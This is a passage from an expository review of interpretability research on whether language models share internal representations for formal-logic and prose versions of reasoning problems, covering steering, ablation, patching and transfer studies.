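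The strongest evidence that the subspace captures something more general comes from other datasets. Fang and colleagues applied the subspace from PrOntoQA to LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions based on Chinese civil service exams, after adjusting only λ. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.4 points in two models. LogiQA 2.0 doesn't use PrOntoQA's invented names, such as "wumpus", so those names can't explain the gain. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

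Even so, the steering might have carried over only a style of writing. It made Llama-3.1-8B use "so" 18% more often and "know" 34% less often. A direction that makes the model more likely to write short, explicit arguments could help it answer exam questions without representing logical relations in a form common to prose and symbols.

In a control on PrOntoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues pushed the activations in random directions, which gave no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy. Pushing them away from the subspace with a negative λ lowered accuracy sharply. These results rule out the idea that any disturbance of the right size would help.

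They do not report a control with shuffled pairs, which would test whether the symbolic proofs matter. They could match each prose proof with the symbolic proof of a different problem, repeat the four steps and steer along the resulting directions. If accuracy improved just as much, the useful directions would be typical of prose proofs and would not depend on the symbolic ones. Another control could keep the names matched but change the logic, for instance by pairing a prose proof that Mip is red with a symbolic proof that Mip is not red. Directions that still correlated would reflect the shared names.

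Fang and colleagues also steer the model only while it reasons in prose. The 32 steering directions come from the prose activations, and the symbolic proofs only help to select them. The researchers never put an activation from a symbolic proof into a prose problem, so the gains from steering don't show that symbolic activations can replace prose ones.

### How human languages compare

Research on human languages is a useful comparison because its evidence for shared representations includes transfer between languages as well as similar activations. In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish reasoning from the knowledge it uses. They wrote multiple-choice problems in arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic, included all the necessary facts in the problems, and translated them into ten languages. They fine-tuned four models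 of about 7 billion parameters in English and tested them in the other nine languages.

Their measure of transfer starts with the problems that a model solves in English and takes the share that it also solves in the other language, with a correction for guessing:

(share also solved − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

With four options, chance accuracy is 0.25. If a model solved 94% of the same problems in Chinese, the result would be (0.94 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.92. Unlike the transfer ratio described earlier, this measure doesn't subtract the model's performance before training, but the models did poorly on these problems then.

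Transfer was often above 90% for seven of the nine languages. The exceptions were mainly languages that a model knew poorly. When Hu and colleagues tested models with extra training in Hebrew, transfer from English to Hebrew rose above 95%. Transfer was much weaker when the models had to recall facts. On commonsense questions, transfer improved as Hu and colleagues added more of the relevant facts to the prompt.

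Hu and colleagues found that translations of a reasoning question produced more similar activations in LLaMA-2-7B, and activated more of the same neurons, than translations of a recall question did. The difference was greatest in the middle layers. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because a sum has the same digits in every language. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that languages share reasoning neurons, but they did not identify particular neurons or intervene on them.

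Later studies have done so, including two from 2025 that Yuan and Su cite. Chen and colleagues switched off neurons shared between languages and found that performance fell in all of those languages. Dumas and colleagues used patching to separate a concept from the language of the output. In the 2026 experiments by Bogdanov and Huang described earlier, however, making activations look more alike across languages sometimes made them less interchangeable.

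Transfer between human languages therefore seems much stronger than the transfer Lin and colleagues found from graphs to prose. But Hu and colleagues translated the same templates, so a problem that calls for a sum in English also calls for one in Chinese, whereas Lin and colleagues' models first had to recognise a scheduling question as a path problem.

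## Removing or transplanting internal activity

Researchers may find a pattern common to a model's activations for formal and prose problems, but to learn whether the model relies on it, they have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and both are 1 if an argument is valid and 0 if it is not. The next layer multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 0, then adds the results. A probe could read whether the argument is valid from either number, but changing the second would never affect the output. If the formal and prose versions of a problem matched only in the second number, a similarity measure would count the match even though it made no difference to the answer.

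Qwen3-8B comes close to this in practice. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) found that from layer 6 onwards, one of the 4,096 numbers in each activation accounts for 99.98% of the variation, much of it at the first token of the text. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variation, so a comparison that included first tokens would largely measure this one number. Yet in later layers, Kean and Boix-Adsera could remove almost all of it without changing the model's answers to logic problems. At layer 6, they preserved the answers only when they kept both this number and a second unusually large one.

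The August 2026 experiments described earlier show that similarity can be a poor guide to what a model uses. Bogdanov and Huang took only problems with valid reasoning in all six languages, ran this reasoning back through the model and swapped the values of shared features between languages. They measured the effect on the model's predictions with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Making the languages look more alike did not reliably make the swaps less disruptive.

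Combining similarity with ablation helps only if both concern the same part of the model. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule, ABBA, but come from vocabularies with no words in common. Representations of the patterns in the two vocabularies were more similar, as measured by CKA, in the middle layers than elsewhere. In these layers, a probe trained to recognise the rules in one vocabulary also worked better in the other, while the identity of the words was harder to decode.

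Zhang and colleagues then removed attention heads from Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy fell most when they removed the heads that most strongly combined information from different parts of the model, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed heads that mainly preserved existing information. The heads that combined information most strongly were most common in the middle layers, where the vocabularies were most alike.

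But Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by how their activity varied together over time, not by whether they responded to ABBA in the same way in both vocabularies, so the damage could have come from something else these heads do. To show that the model uses the shared representation of ABBA, they would need to replace it with the representation of another rule, such as AABB, and check whether the model continued the pattern differently.

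### Formulating a sum and working it out

Word problems are a good place to try such a replacement because solving them involves two separate tasks. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls these abstract formulation (finding the right expression) and arithmetic computation (evaluating it). In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the formulation is 12 × (50/60) and the computation gives 10.

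Cheng and colleagues tested each skill separately with four versions of the same problem:

- **Original:** the story, with the number 10 as the answer.
- **Arithmetic computation:** the bare expression 12 × (50/60), with the same answer.
- **Numerical abstraction:** the story, with the expression as the answer.
- **Symbolic abstraction:** a story in which Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, with x × (y/60) as the answer.

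The first two are a matched pair of problems, one in prose and one formal. The symbolic version is still a prose problem because it only replaces the numbers with letters.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. When models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families had to answer without writing any reasoning, they made fewer mistakes in formulating expressions than in computing them. Chain of thought then raised accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

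| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic computation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought evidently helps mostly with the arithmetic. Symbolic abstraction improved little, even though the models had room to improve. Llama-3 8B rose only from 45.7% to 56.7%, and Qwen2.5 32B gained about one point from 76.8%.

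The difference between the two kinds of abstraction is harder to explain, since both require the same expression. Different grading methods may account for some of it. A mathematics program checked the numerical expressions, while GPT-4o-mini judged the symbolic ones and agreed with human graders 94% of the time. Models asked to give the expression immediately may also be more likely to start simplifying it when it contains numbers rather than symbols.

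Whether formulating or computing an expression is harder also depends on how many steps the problem takes. On SVAMP, where each story takes a single step but may contain irrelevant numbers, even the smallest Llama models computed expressions well, often better than they formulated them.

A wrong answer to a story problem may therefore have nothing to do with the prose. Chain of thought raised Llama-3 8B's score by 64.8 points on stories and by the same amount on bare expressions, as we would expect if weak arithmetic limited its accuracy on both. A model with weak arithmetic could fail both the prose and formal versions of the same problem, even if it understood the story perfectly.

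### Following a sum through the layers

Cheng and colleagues next examined whether a model also separates the two skills internally when it answers immediately. They generated 3,600 simple problems from 1,200 templates, which came in pairs that differed only slightly. For example, someone with apples might get more in one version and give some away in the other.

The first step was to convert activations from every layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if each layer were the last. In Llama-3 8B, information about the operation, such as "+" or "add", reached the final token of the problem at layers 13 and 14, and information about the numbers reached it at layers 15 and 16. The feed-forward blocks began to produce the answer at layer 18.

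These scores show only what is readable at each layer, so Cheng and colleagues checked them by patching. They measured the effect of each patch as

effect = (D_patched − D_recipient) ÷ (D_source − D_recipient)

where D is the difference between the model's scores for the source problem's answer and the recipient problem's answer. The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the model favour the source's answer as strongly as in the source run. For example, if D is 6 in the source run, −4 in the recipient run and 1 after the patch, the effect is (1 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.5.

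The clearest test used two stories with different operations and different numbers. The source story required 5 + 3 = 8, and the recipient story required 11 − 7 = 4. If layers 13 and 14 carry only the operation, a patch there should make the model add the recipient's own numbers and answer 18, which is the answer to neither story. The results followed this prediction:

| Layer patched | What the patch brings from the source | Effect on the answer |
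|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition | 18 (11 + 7) becomes more likely, most of all at layer 14 |
| 15–16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 18 becomes less likely and 8 more likely |
| 18 | The computation of 5 + 3 | 8 is almost certain |

Qwen2.5 7B and 14B go through the same stages at later layers. In the 7B model, the operation appears at around layers 18 to 20 and the computation starts at layer 22 or 23. In the 14B model, the operation appears at layers 29 to 32 and the computation starts at layer 36.

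### Transplanting "x minus y"

The source story can also contain letters instead of numbers. For example, someone has x apples and gives away y of them. At the end of this problem, the model is about to write "x", the first token of "x − y". Cheng and colleagues patched the activation from that point into a story in which someone has 5 apples and gets 3 more.

Without the patch, the model answers 8. When the patch came from layer 13, the answer 2 began to grow more likely, and by layer 15 it was more likely than 8. The 2 could not have come from the patch itself, because the source story contained letters instead of numbers. It could not have come from the recipient story alone either, because that story is about addition. The model must have taken the subtraction from the source story and applied it to the recipient story's 5 and 3.

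The patch moved content from one version of a problem to another, and the later layers used it as they would have used the content it replaced. It worked almost as well when the two stories came from unrelated templates. Patches from multiplication and division problems changed addition problems in the same way. So the activation at these layers seems to represent the operation itself, regardless of the story's details or whether the quantities are letters or numbers.

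Cheng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of 2 and 8 but not of "x", which the patch also makes more likely. They expected this to lower the probabilities of both numbers somewhat. After the patch, 2 becomes more likely than 8. This establishes that the patch transferred the subtraction, but not how often the model would write 2.

A more important limit is that both problems are stories in English. To show that formal and prose problems share representations, the patch would have to come from a bare expression such as "x − y" or "9 − 4 =". The experiment on arithmetic neurons described earlier comes closer, because it patched activity between symbols, word problems and code, and it suggests that such a patch would work. But its problems share the same digits, while a logical symbol such as ∀ doesn't appear in ordinary prose, so the result may not extend to logic.

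Even a successful patch from a bare expression would not distinguish a common middle from routing. Cheng and colleagues found that the operation comes first and the arithmetic afterwards, which is consistent with both explanations.

### The smallest subspace that preserves logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera went further in removing activity. Instead of replacing one activation, they deleted nearly everything in a layer and looked for the smallest part that a model needs to judge simple logical arguments. They call their method the minimal viable subspace. It has four steps:

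1. Choose a layer and a number of directions, k, which is the *rank* of the subspace.
2. Replace the activation h of every token at that layer with its projection onto k directions: h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ). Here μ is the average activation over unrelated text, and the columns of U are the k directions, which are perpendicular and of length 1.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and adjust U to minimise the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the projection.
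4. Repeat this for other ranks and layers, and find the lowest rank that preserves accuracy on new problems.

With a rank of 1, the projection keeps one number for each token. If an activation lies 3 units from the average along the chosen direction and 40 units from it in other directions, the projection keeps the 3 and deletes the 40.

The method looks for directions that preserve the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes, and doesn't use the correct answers. The rank it finds is an upper limit on the rank needed, since the search could miss a smaller subspace that also works.

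Once they have a subspace, Kean and Boix-Adsera can do the opposite and delete only that part:

h′ = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Retaining the subspace tests whether it is enough for logic, and ablating it tests whether logic depends on it. The ablation reuses the same directions, so both tests concern exactly the same part of the activation.

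Each argument had a rule, a fact and a conclusion. In one example, the rule is that if the desk is cool then it is pink, the fact is that the desk is pink, and the conclusion is that the desk is cool. This is invalid because the desk could be pink without being cool. The model had to answer 1 for a valid argument and 2 for an invalid one, without writing any reasoning.

Kean and Boix-Adsera built the arguments by combining 2 vocabularies, 48 sets of content, 14 ways of phrasing the rule and 8 argument forms. The eight forms are positive and negative versions of two valid and two invalid forms. Kean and Boix-Adsera removed 32 arguments in which a noun and a verb had the same stem, which left 10,720. They searched for the subspace using ordinary words and 11 of the phrasings, then tested it on new content, on the other three phrasings and on made-up words.

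The required rank generally fell in deeper layers. A rank of 2 was enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. In Gemma-4-12B, which has 48, a rank of 1 was enough at layer 21. These are much smaller than the 10-dimensional and 32-dimensional subspaces described in the previous section. The effects, averaged over the two models, were as follows:

| Task | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
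|---|---|---|
| One-step logical arguments (97–99% correct in the intact models) | 96–99% | 50–51%, about chance |
| Factual questions, word recall, cognitive control, multiplication | At or below chance | Almost unchanged |
| Predicting ordinary text | Badly disrupted | Almost unchanged |
| Deductions of up to three steps | Impaired | Impaired |

The first two rows show what psychologists call a double dissociation. One intervention spares logic and destroys the other abilities, and its opposite does the reverse. General damage to the model can't explain this, because word recall and multiplication would then have declined under the ablation too.

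The three-step deductions used categories with invented names, as PrOntoQA does. In an earlier version, every false statement mentioned a category that was not in the premises, so a model could get every problem right by checking for such categories, without any deduction. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version but 73.6% after Kean and Boix-Adsera removed the shortcut.

### An inference or only its verdict?

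A single number per token is very little to reason with. The model may finish the deduction before layer 21 or 22, with the subspace holding only the result. All the earlier layers run normally in these experiments, so they can still compare the rule with the fact and compute whether the conclusion follows. The later layers would then need only "valid" or "invalid", which one number can represent.

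Several of the results fit this explanation. Probes can read an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B, and the layers Kean and Boix-Adsera chose are near where validity first becomes readable. A straight line separates valid from invalid arguments within Qwen's two-dimensional subspace. The fall in rank with depth also makes sense, because a model must keep the details of the rule and the fact until it reaches a verdict, and can drop them afterwards.

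Gemma's activations offer some evidence that its subspace encodes more than the verdict. In a two-dimensional version of the subspace, they cluster by argument form. Two of these forms are valid, and they would not be expected to form separate clusters if the subspace encoded only the verdict. But the one-dimensional subspace was enough to preserve accuracy, so correct answers may not depend on this extra detail.

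In the last layer that Kean and Boix-Adsera tested in Qwen3-8B, the subspace stores the choice between writing "1" and writing "2". Ablating it there reduced accuracy on factual questions with the options 1 and 2 to 0%, but did not reduce accuracy when the same questions had the options A and B. At layer 22, ablation had little effect on accuracy on factual questions even with the options 1 and 2, so the subspace at that depth must hold something other than the output label.

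None of the main control tasks asks for a verdict without a deduction. The factual questions ask the model to choose the better of two answers, not to judge whether one statement is right. A useful control would be "Paris is in France. Answer 1 if this is true, or 2 if it is false." If removing the logic subspace also ruined these judgements, the subspace would represent "correct" or "incorrect" in general. The damage to the three-step deductions doesn't settle this, because they require both a deduction and a verdict.

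Patching could test whether the subspace takes part in the inference itself. At an earlier layer, before probes can read the verdict, researchers could replace only the part of the activation that lies in that layer's subspace. If the replacement changed "the desk is cool" to "the desk is pink" and the model's verdict changed accordingly, the subspace would hold a premise that the model was still using. The subspace would probably need to be larger at that layer.

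The experiment provides little evidence about formal notation, because 13 of the 14 phrasings are ordinary sentences. The other, which Kean and Boix-Adsera call "semi-formal", has rules such as "Rule: if P then W", which replace the content with letters but keep "if" and "then". It accounts for 768 of the 10,720 arguments, about 7%. It was also among the 11 phrasings they used to find the subspace, so its results can't show whether a subspace found in prose works for symbols.

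The three held-out phrasings are better evidence about variety within prose than about formal notation. One describes the set of trains as a subset of the set of bolts, which is close to how a mathematician would write it but is still in words. The natural next step would be to find a subspace using only prose and then test it on arguments in first-order logic. If retaining the subspace preserved accuracy on both prose and logic, and ablating it lowered both to chance, that would be good evidence that the two forms share a representation by the middle of the model, even if that representation encodes only the verdict.

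### The human brain as a model for the experiment

Kean and Boix-Adsera took the idea for their experiment from research on people. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 29 adults and tested two men with severe aphasia to find out whether people reason using the brain areas that process language.

They first located each person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. They then measured whether these areas responded more when the reasoning was harder. In the deduction task, 23 people judged arguments about coloured blocks. The easier arguments used modus ponens, and the harder ones used modus tollens, which goes from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". In other tasks, people had to discover a rule that transforms lists of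 numbers, or find the odd one out among geometric patterns.

Reading sentences instead of made-up words raised the response of the language areas by 1.55 percentage points. Judging harder arguments instead of easier ones changed it by −0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Discovering a rule instead of applying one raised it by 0.26 points, a small but statistically significant increase. The harder arguments did produce a stronger response in several frontal and parietal areas outside the language network.

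The two men with aphasia had such severe problems with grammar that they struggled to work out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet they discovered 19 of 25 and 39 of 40 number rules, about as well as people without brain damage. They also scored well above the average for their ages on a standard test of visual patterns. They could not take the test with the coloured blocks because it was in words. The evidence that people can deduce without language therefore comes mainly from tests of visual patterns, which also require induction.

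None of this separates formal reasoning from reasoning in prose. The arguments about blocks were all written in sentences, some with made-up words, and no participant saw them in logical notation. The main comparison subtracts the response to one set of sentences from the response to another, which removes whatever the two responses share, including activity from reading. The language areas responded strongly to both the easy and the hard arguments. Kean and colleagues expected this, noting that the brain has to parse an argument in sentences before another system can solve it.

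If anything, this picture fits well with a common mechanism for formal and prose problems. A person might read sentences with one system and formulas with another, then solve both kinds of problem with a third. But the picture also fits separate mechanisms, since the brain could have one reasoning system for arguments in sentences and another for formulas, both outside the language areas. Earlier brain scans that Kean and colleagues cite give some reason to keep this possibility open. Understanding computer code activates a general-purpose network that their syllogisms did not, though code differs from syllogisms in content as well as notation.

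Kean and Boix-Adsera's ablation has the same limit, because it separates logic from predicting ordinary text but does not separate one form of logic problem from another.

### Representations that change as the model reasons

Cheng and colleagues, like Kean and Boix-Adsera, studied models that answer immediately. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning may represent a problem very differently by the end. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* follows this change in QwQ-32B as it solves Mystery BlocksWorld, in which "pick up" might become "attack" and "put down" might become "succumb".

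The researchers gave the model 300 puzzles in each of 15 sets of names. At regular points in its chain of thought, they averaged its activations where it mentioned each action. They then subtracted the average over all the actions, leaving what distinguishes each action from the others.

At first, the activations for "attack" in one set of names had little in common with those for the equivalent action in another set. They became much more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the model's reasoning, around when it usually stopped examining single actions and started combining them into plans. Meanwhile, the activations for different actions grew less alike, so the model wasn't simply representing everything in the same way.

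The same happened when the puzzle used its ordinary names. Early in the reasoning, the activation for "pick up" was almost unrelated to the average calculated from the misleading names, but it moved towards that average as the model continued. The model seems to build a representation of what each action does in the puzzle, even when the action's name already describes it.

To test whether the new representations help, the researchers collected them from successful solutions and blended them into other attempts between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. They used either representations from the same set of names or averages across all the sets. With the first set of names, the averages raised accuracy from 33% to 44%. Across 14 sets the gain was only about 4 points, and even this figure is somewhat too high because it uses the best of four layers for each set.

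A stricter test replaced each action's activations with that action's average across all names. This preserved accuracy better than using the wrong action's average. But the model did reasonably well even when every action received the same vector, presumably because it could recover the differences from the rest of the text. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. So the model uses these representations, but much of its success must depend on something else.

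All the versions of the puzzle are in prose, so the results concern new names, not new notation. They still matter for comparisons of formal and prose problems because they show that the timing of a measurement can change its result. If researchers had compared "attack" with its equivalents at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, they might have concluded that the model represented each version separately, but a few thousand tokens later they would have found substantial overlap.

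Low similarity between formal and prose problems at the end of the question therefore doesn't rule out a common representation later. This also applies to models without special training in reasoning. When the researchers ran QwQ-32B's reasoning through the base model it was made from, the base model's activations changed in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. The base model evidently already had the ability but would not normally have written the text that brings it out.

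Measuring later creates another problem, because a model given a problem in first-order logic may begin its chain of thought by restating it in English. After that, a comparison with the prose version is largely between two English texts, and the activations will look alike even if the model has no common representation of ∀ and "every". Researchers could avoid this by giving the model a fixed piece of reasoning in the same form as the question, in symbols for the formal version and in sentences for the prose version. They could then patch activations between the two at several points, using problems with different answers, to test whether the versions become interchangeable as the reasoning goes on.

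## A study that finds separate representations, and how it fits with the shared subspaces

Most of the studies so far examined only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues measured transfer without looking at activations, and Yuan and Su compared activations without training the models. *Reasoning Compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures accuracy, activations and transfer on the same matched pairs. Its conclusion seems to contradict the reports of a shared subspace.

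The researchers found that converting formal problems into prose consistently lowered accuracy. The two versions activated largely separate representations, and learning on one version helped little with the other. They then used a method they call *abstraction-based alignment*, which trains models to translate each prose problem into its formal version. This significantly improved reasoning, but the representations stayed largely distinct and transfer was still limited. After intervening on the activations, they concluded that the improvement came from better routing and not from merging the representations.

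The paper's abstract gives the direction of these results but no numbers, and it doesn't name the models or the tasks. "Largely separate" could describe a transfer ratio of 0.05 or one of 0.3, which would suggest quite different amounts of overlap. The choice of formal language also matters, because separate representations would be less surprising for an invented notation that a model has to learn during the experiment than for Python, which it has seen a great deal of in training.

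### Merging and routing

A small example shows how a model could improve without merging anything. Suppose that one middle layer of a model uses two numbers to record whether Mo is a wug or a fep. The first number holds this fact when the model reads prose, and the second holds it when the model reads logic:

| Version | Mo is a wug | Mo is a fep |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Logic | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

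Later in the model, a deduction mechanism uses only the second number. This works for logic problems, but the number is 0 for every prose problem, so the mechanism does no better than chance on them.

Training could solve this in two ways. If it *merges* the representations, the earlier layers change so that "Mo is a wug" in prose also produces (0, 1). If it creates a *route*, the prose problem still produces (1, 0), but the next layer copies the first number into the second, which gives (1, 1). In both cases the deduction mechanism receives a 1, so accuracy on prose improves by the same amount.

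Training a model to translate doesn't favour merging. To write "Wug(Mo)" after reading "Mo is a wug", the model only needs to learn which symbols to write when the first number is 1. Most of the models Howe and Wingate trained learned to translate without merging their vocabularies.

Human languages may work differently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that some neurons move activations from various languages towards a common space in the middle layers, close to the one for English, and that others move activations towards the space of a particular language. Languages share more of the first kind of neuron as the activations approach the common space, although Japanese has more of its own. If prose and logic met in a similar space, a researcher would find separate representations in the layers before it and a merged one a few layers later.

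### Which intervention can tell them apart

In the example, researchers could distinguish merging from routing by removing one number at a time, just before the layer that does the copying:

| Number removed | After merging | After routing |
|---|---|---|
| First (prose) | The model still solves both versions | The model fails on prose and still solves logic |
| Second (logic) | The model fails on both versions | The model fails on logic and still solves prose |

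The result of this test depends on the layer. After the copying, removing the second number would make the model fail on both versions whether or not training had merged the representations, and removing the first would not hurt performance. A researcher who tested only a layer after the copying could mistake routing for merging. In a real model, the researcher wouldn't know in advance where the copying happens, so they would have to repeat the test across the layers.

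Patching a whole activation is much less informative here. Suppose a researcher takes the activation (0, −1) from the logic version about a fep and puts it into the prose version about a wug. The deduction mechanism reads −1 and treats Mo as a fep. This would happen after merging, after routing or before any training, because the patch brings the logic code with it. It shows that the mechanism can work during a prose problem, but not that information from the prose normally reaches it.

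A researcher could also compare the model before and after it learns to translate, by running the trained model on a prose problem and replacing the output of the suspected route with the output the model gave at the same place before that training. If the improvement on prose disappears while accuracy on logic stays the same, the route was responsible for the improvement. The strength of the evidence for routing in *Reasoning Compartmentalization* depends on whether its interventions could separate the two explanations in this way.

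A patch can also raise accuracy just by making "yes" more likely. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), which tests whether information that a model holds affects its decision, has a useful control for this. The researchers take an activation from a prompt that states a constraint and patch it into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one from which they have removed it. In the first, the patch must increase the log-probability of the right answer, relative to a tempting wrong one, by more than 1, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by at least 2.7. In the second, the change must be no greater than 1 in either direction. For Mo, the equivalent would be a patch that helps when the prompt contains the rule that all wugs are daxes and does little when it doesn't.

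A route from prose to formal machinery may also be too small to see in a comparison of whole activations. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how models keep track of statements that hold only in a particular context. For example, a box may be red, but Ann may think it is blue. The models represent the context separately from the colour, and the researchers could control which context a model used by changing at most four directions. Directions found for one type of context worked for others, though only partly in one of the three models. If a route from prose to formal machinery depended on so few directions, training could create it while barely changing how similar the activations are.

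In the same experiments, the models used one subspace to report a fact and a different one to reason with it. This matters for tests of translation because a model could learn to write the right formula from directions that its deduction mechanism doesn't use. However, the reasoning task involved only one rule for sorting colours, so the separation may not hold more generally.

### Training the conversion directly

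If models can already solve formal problems well, it might be possible to convert prose activations into formal ones before the model learns to do so itself. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries a similar conversion with syllogisms. It pairs each syllogism about familiar things with one that has the same form but uses letters, such as "All A are B", and trains a small network for each layer, called an Abstractor, to predict the second syllogism's activation from the first's. The aim is to make the model rely less on what it knows about the familiar things. Both versions are written in sentences, so the experiment changes the content and not the notation, but the same method could work on matched problems in prose and logical notation.

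How the researchers choose the training targets makes the results harder to interpret. If the matching abstract syllogism isn't suitable as a target, they use the most similar one with the same argument form and validity. If there is none, they use the most similar one with the same validity, whatever its form. The network then learns to imitate an argument that may match the original only in validity. An Abstractor could therefore improve accuracy by supplying "valid" or "invalid" to the later layers, without converting the premises into abstract form.

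It's also uncertain whether one conversion can work for every problem. *Vernier* (2026) examines causal questions in two wordings, one of which models answer less accurately, and looks for a fixed change that would make activations for the harder wording work like those for the easier one. Adding the average difference between the two sets of activations had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CLadder, a set of causal questions. More flexible linear maps lowered accuracy on the harder wording from 54% to 48% and widened the accuracy gap between the wordings from 8.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Small neural networks also failed to close the gap, and one widened Qwen2.5-14B's gap on another benchmark from 27.5 to 59.0 points.

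In the example about Mo, a fixed map would work perfectly because the route only has to copy one number into another. The failures in *Vernier* suggest that a route between real representations may have to depend on the content of the problem. But the researchers may have missed a better map. On tasks that weren't about causes, a nonlinear map did partly align the two wordings.

### Teaching a model to write the abstraction

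A model can also do the translation in writing, where researchers can check it. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to put school mathematics problems into symbols before solving them. Suppose Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. The method finds Jung's age in four steps:

1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large model, identifies the relevant numbers and replaces them with symbols, so that 12 becomes "in0" and 2 becomes "in1".
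2. The smaller model being trained splits the question into simpler ones and answers them in symbols, arriving at out0 = in0 + in1.
3. A script extracts the equations from this answer.
4. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, puts the numbers back in and calculates 14.

Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on solutions that the large model had rewritten in symbols. The models learned the format, but on new problems they often wrote equations that didn't fit the question. They had even more trouble writing equations without surrounding sentences. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where mathematics mostly appears in context.

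They therefore added GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for writing equations close to the expected ones:

reward = r_max × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer version)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and "edits" is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace. If the model writes a minus sign instead of the plus in "out0 = in0 + in1", one of the five symbols is wrong and it earns 80% of r_max. A nearly correct answer thus earns more than a completely wrong one. But the reward also depends on the order of the terms in a sum. The equally correct "out0 = in1 + in0" needs two edits and earns only 60% of r_max, although it also earns the separate reward for a correct answer.

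Averaged over all the models, the training removed almost all of the accuracy loss from changing the numbers in a problem and reduced the loss from adding irrelevant information. When both names and numbers changed, the models also did better than models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary written solutions. This comparison separates the benefit of abstraction from the benefit of reinforcement learning in general.

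The tools may account for some of this. SymPy calculates with 1,600 as easily as with 16, and Długosz and colleagues traced part of the difficulty of GSM-Symbolic, one of the two benchmarks used, to its larger numbers. The large model may also have helped with irrelevant information, since it selects which numbers to replace before the smaller model starts. Gao and colleagues report gains on competition mathematics and on BBH, a varied set of hard reasoning tasks. These gains more strongly suggest a change in the model itself, because an equation solver can't help with much of BBH. Even so, we would expect better accuracy after learning to abstract with either routing or merging.

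### The same signal in dissimilar activations

Routing seems to conflict with the claim that the representations stay separate. If a prose problem ends up in the formal machinery, its activation must at some point contain something that this machinery can use, as (1, 1) does in the example. The prose and formal versions would then share that part, but they can still look very different if it is small compared with the rest of the activation.

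Suppose now that each activation has three numbers. The first records the fact about Mo in both versions, the second is large in prose, and the third is large in logic. "Mo is a wug" gives (1, 3, 0) in prose and (1, 0, 3) in logic. The shared component has a squared length of 1, and each version has its own component with a squared length of 9. The total squared length is 10, so the cosine similarity is

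(1 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.1

Yet a later layer that reads only the first number receives exactly the same signal from both.

If Mo is a fep, the first number becomes −1 and the prose activation becomes (−1, 3, 0). Its cosine similarity to the prose activation for a wug is (−1 + 9) ÷ 10 = 0.8. By this measure, "Mo is a wug" in prose is far more similar to the opposite statement in prose than to the same statement in logic. The later layer can still distinguish the two prose statements because it doesn't use the numbers that make them similar.

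A researcher who compared whole activations in this model would correctly report largely separate representations, while one who searched for common directions would find the first number and correctly report a shared subspace. Subtracting the average activation for each format, a routine step in the analysis, can also change the result. If wugs and feps are equally common, the average is (0, 3, 0) in prose and (0, 0, 3) in logic. Subtracting each average leaves (1, 0, 0) for a wug in both versions, and the cosine similarity rises from 0.1 to 1. CKA includes this subtraction, so it would also give a perfect score.

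This could explain why *Reasoning Compartmentalization* and Yuan and Su reached such different conclusions. Yuan and Su found that whole activations group more by form than by concept, but that within ten directions they group more by concept than by form. The 32 directions that Fang and colleagues found would also be a small part of an activation with thousands of numbers.

But the explanation holds only if later layers use the shared part for reasoning, and the interventions in the two subspace studies don't establish this. The shared directions may encode only the topic or the names, while the deduction happens in the parts that differ.

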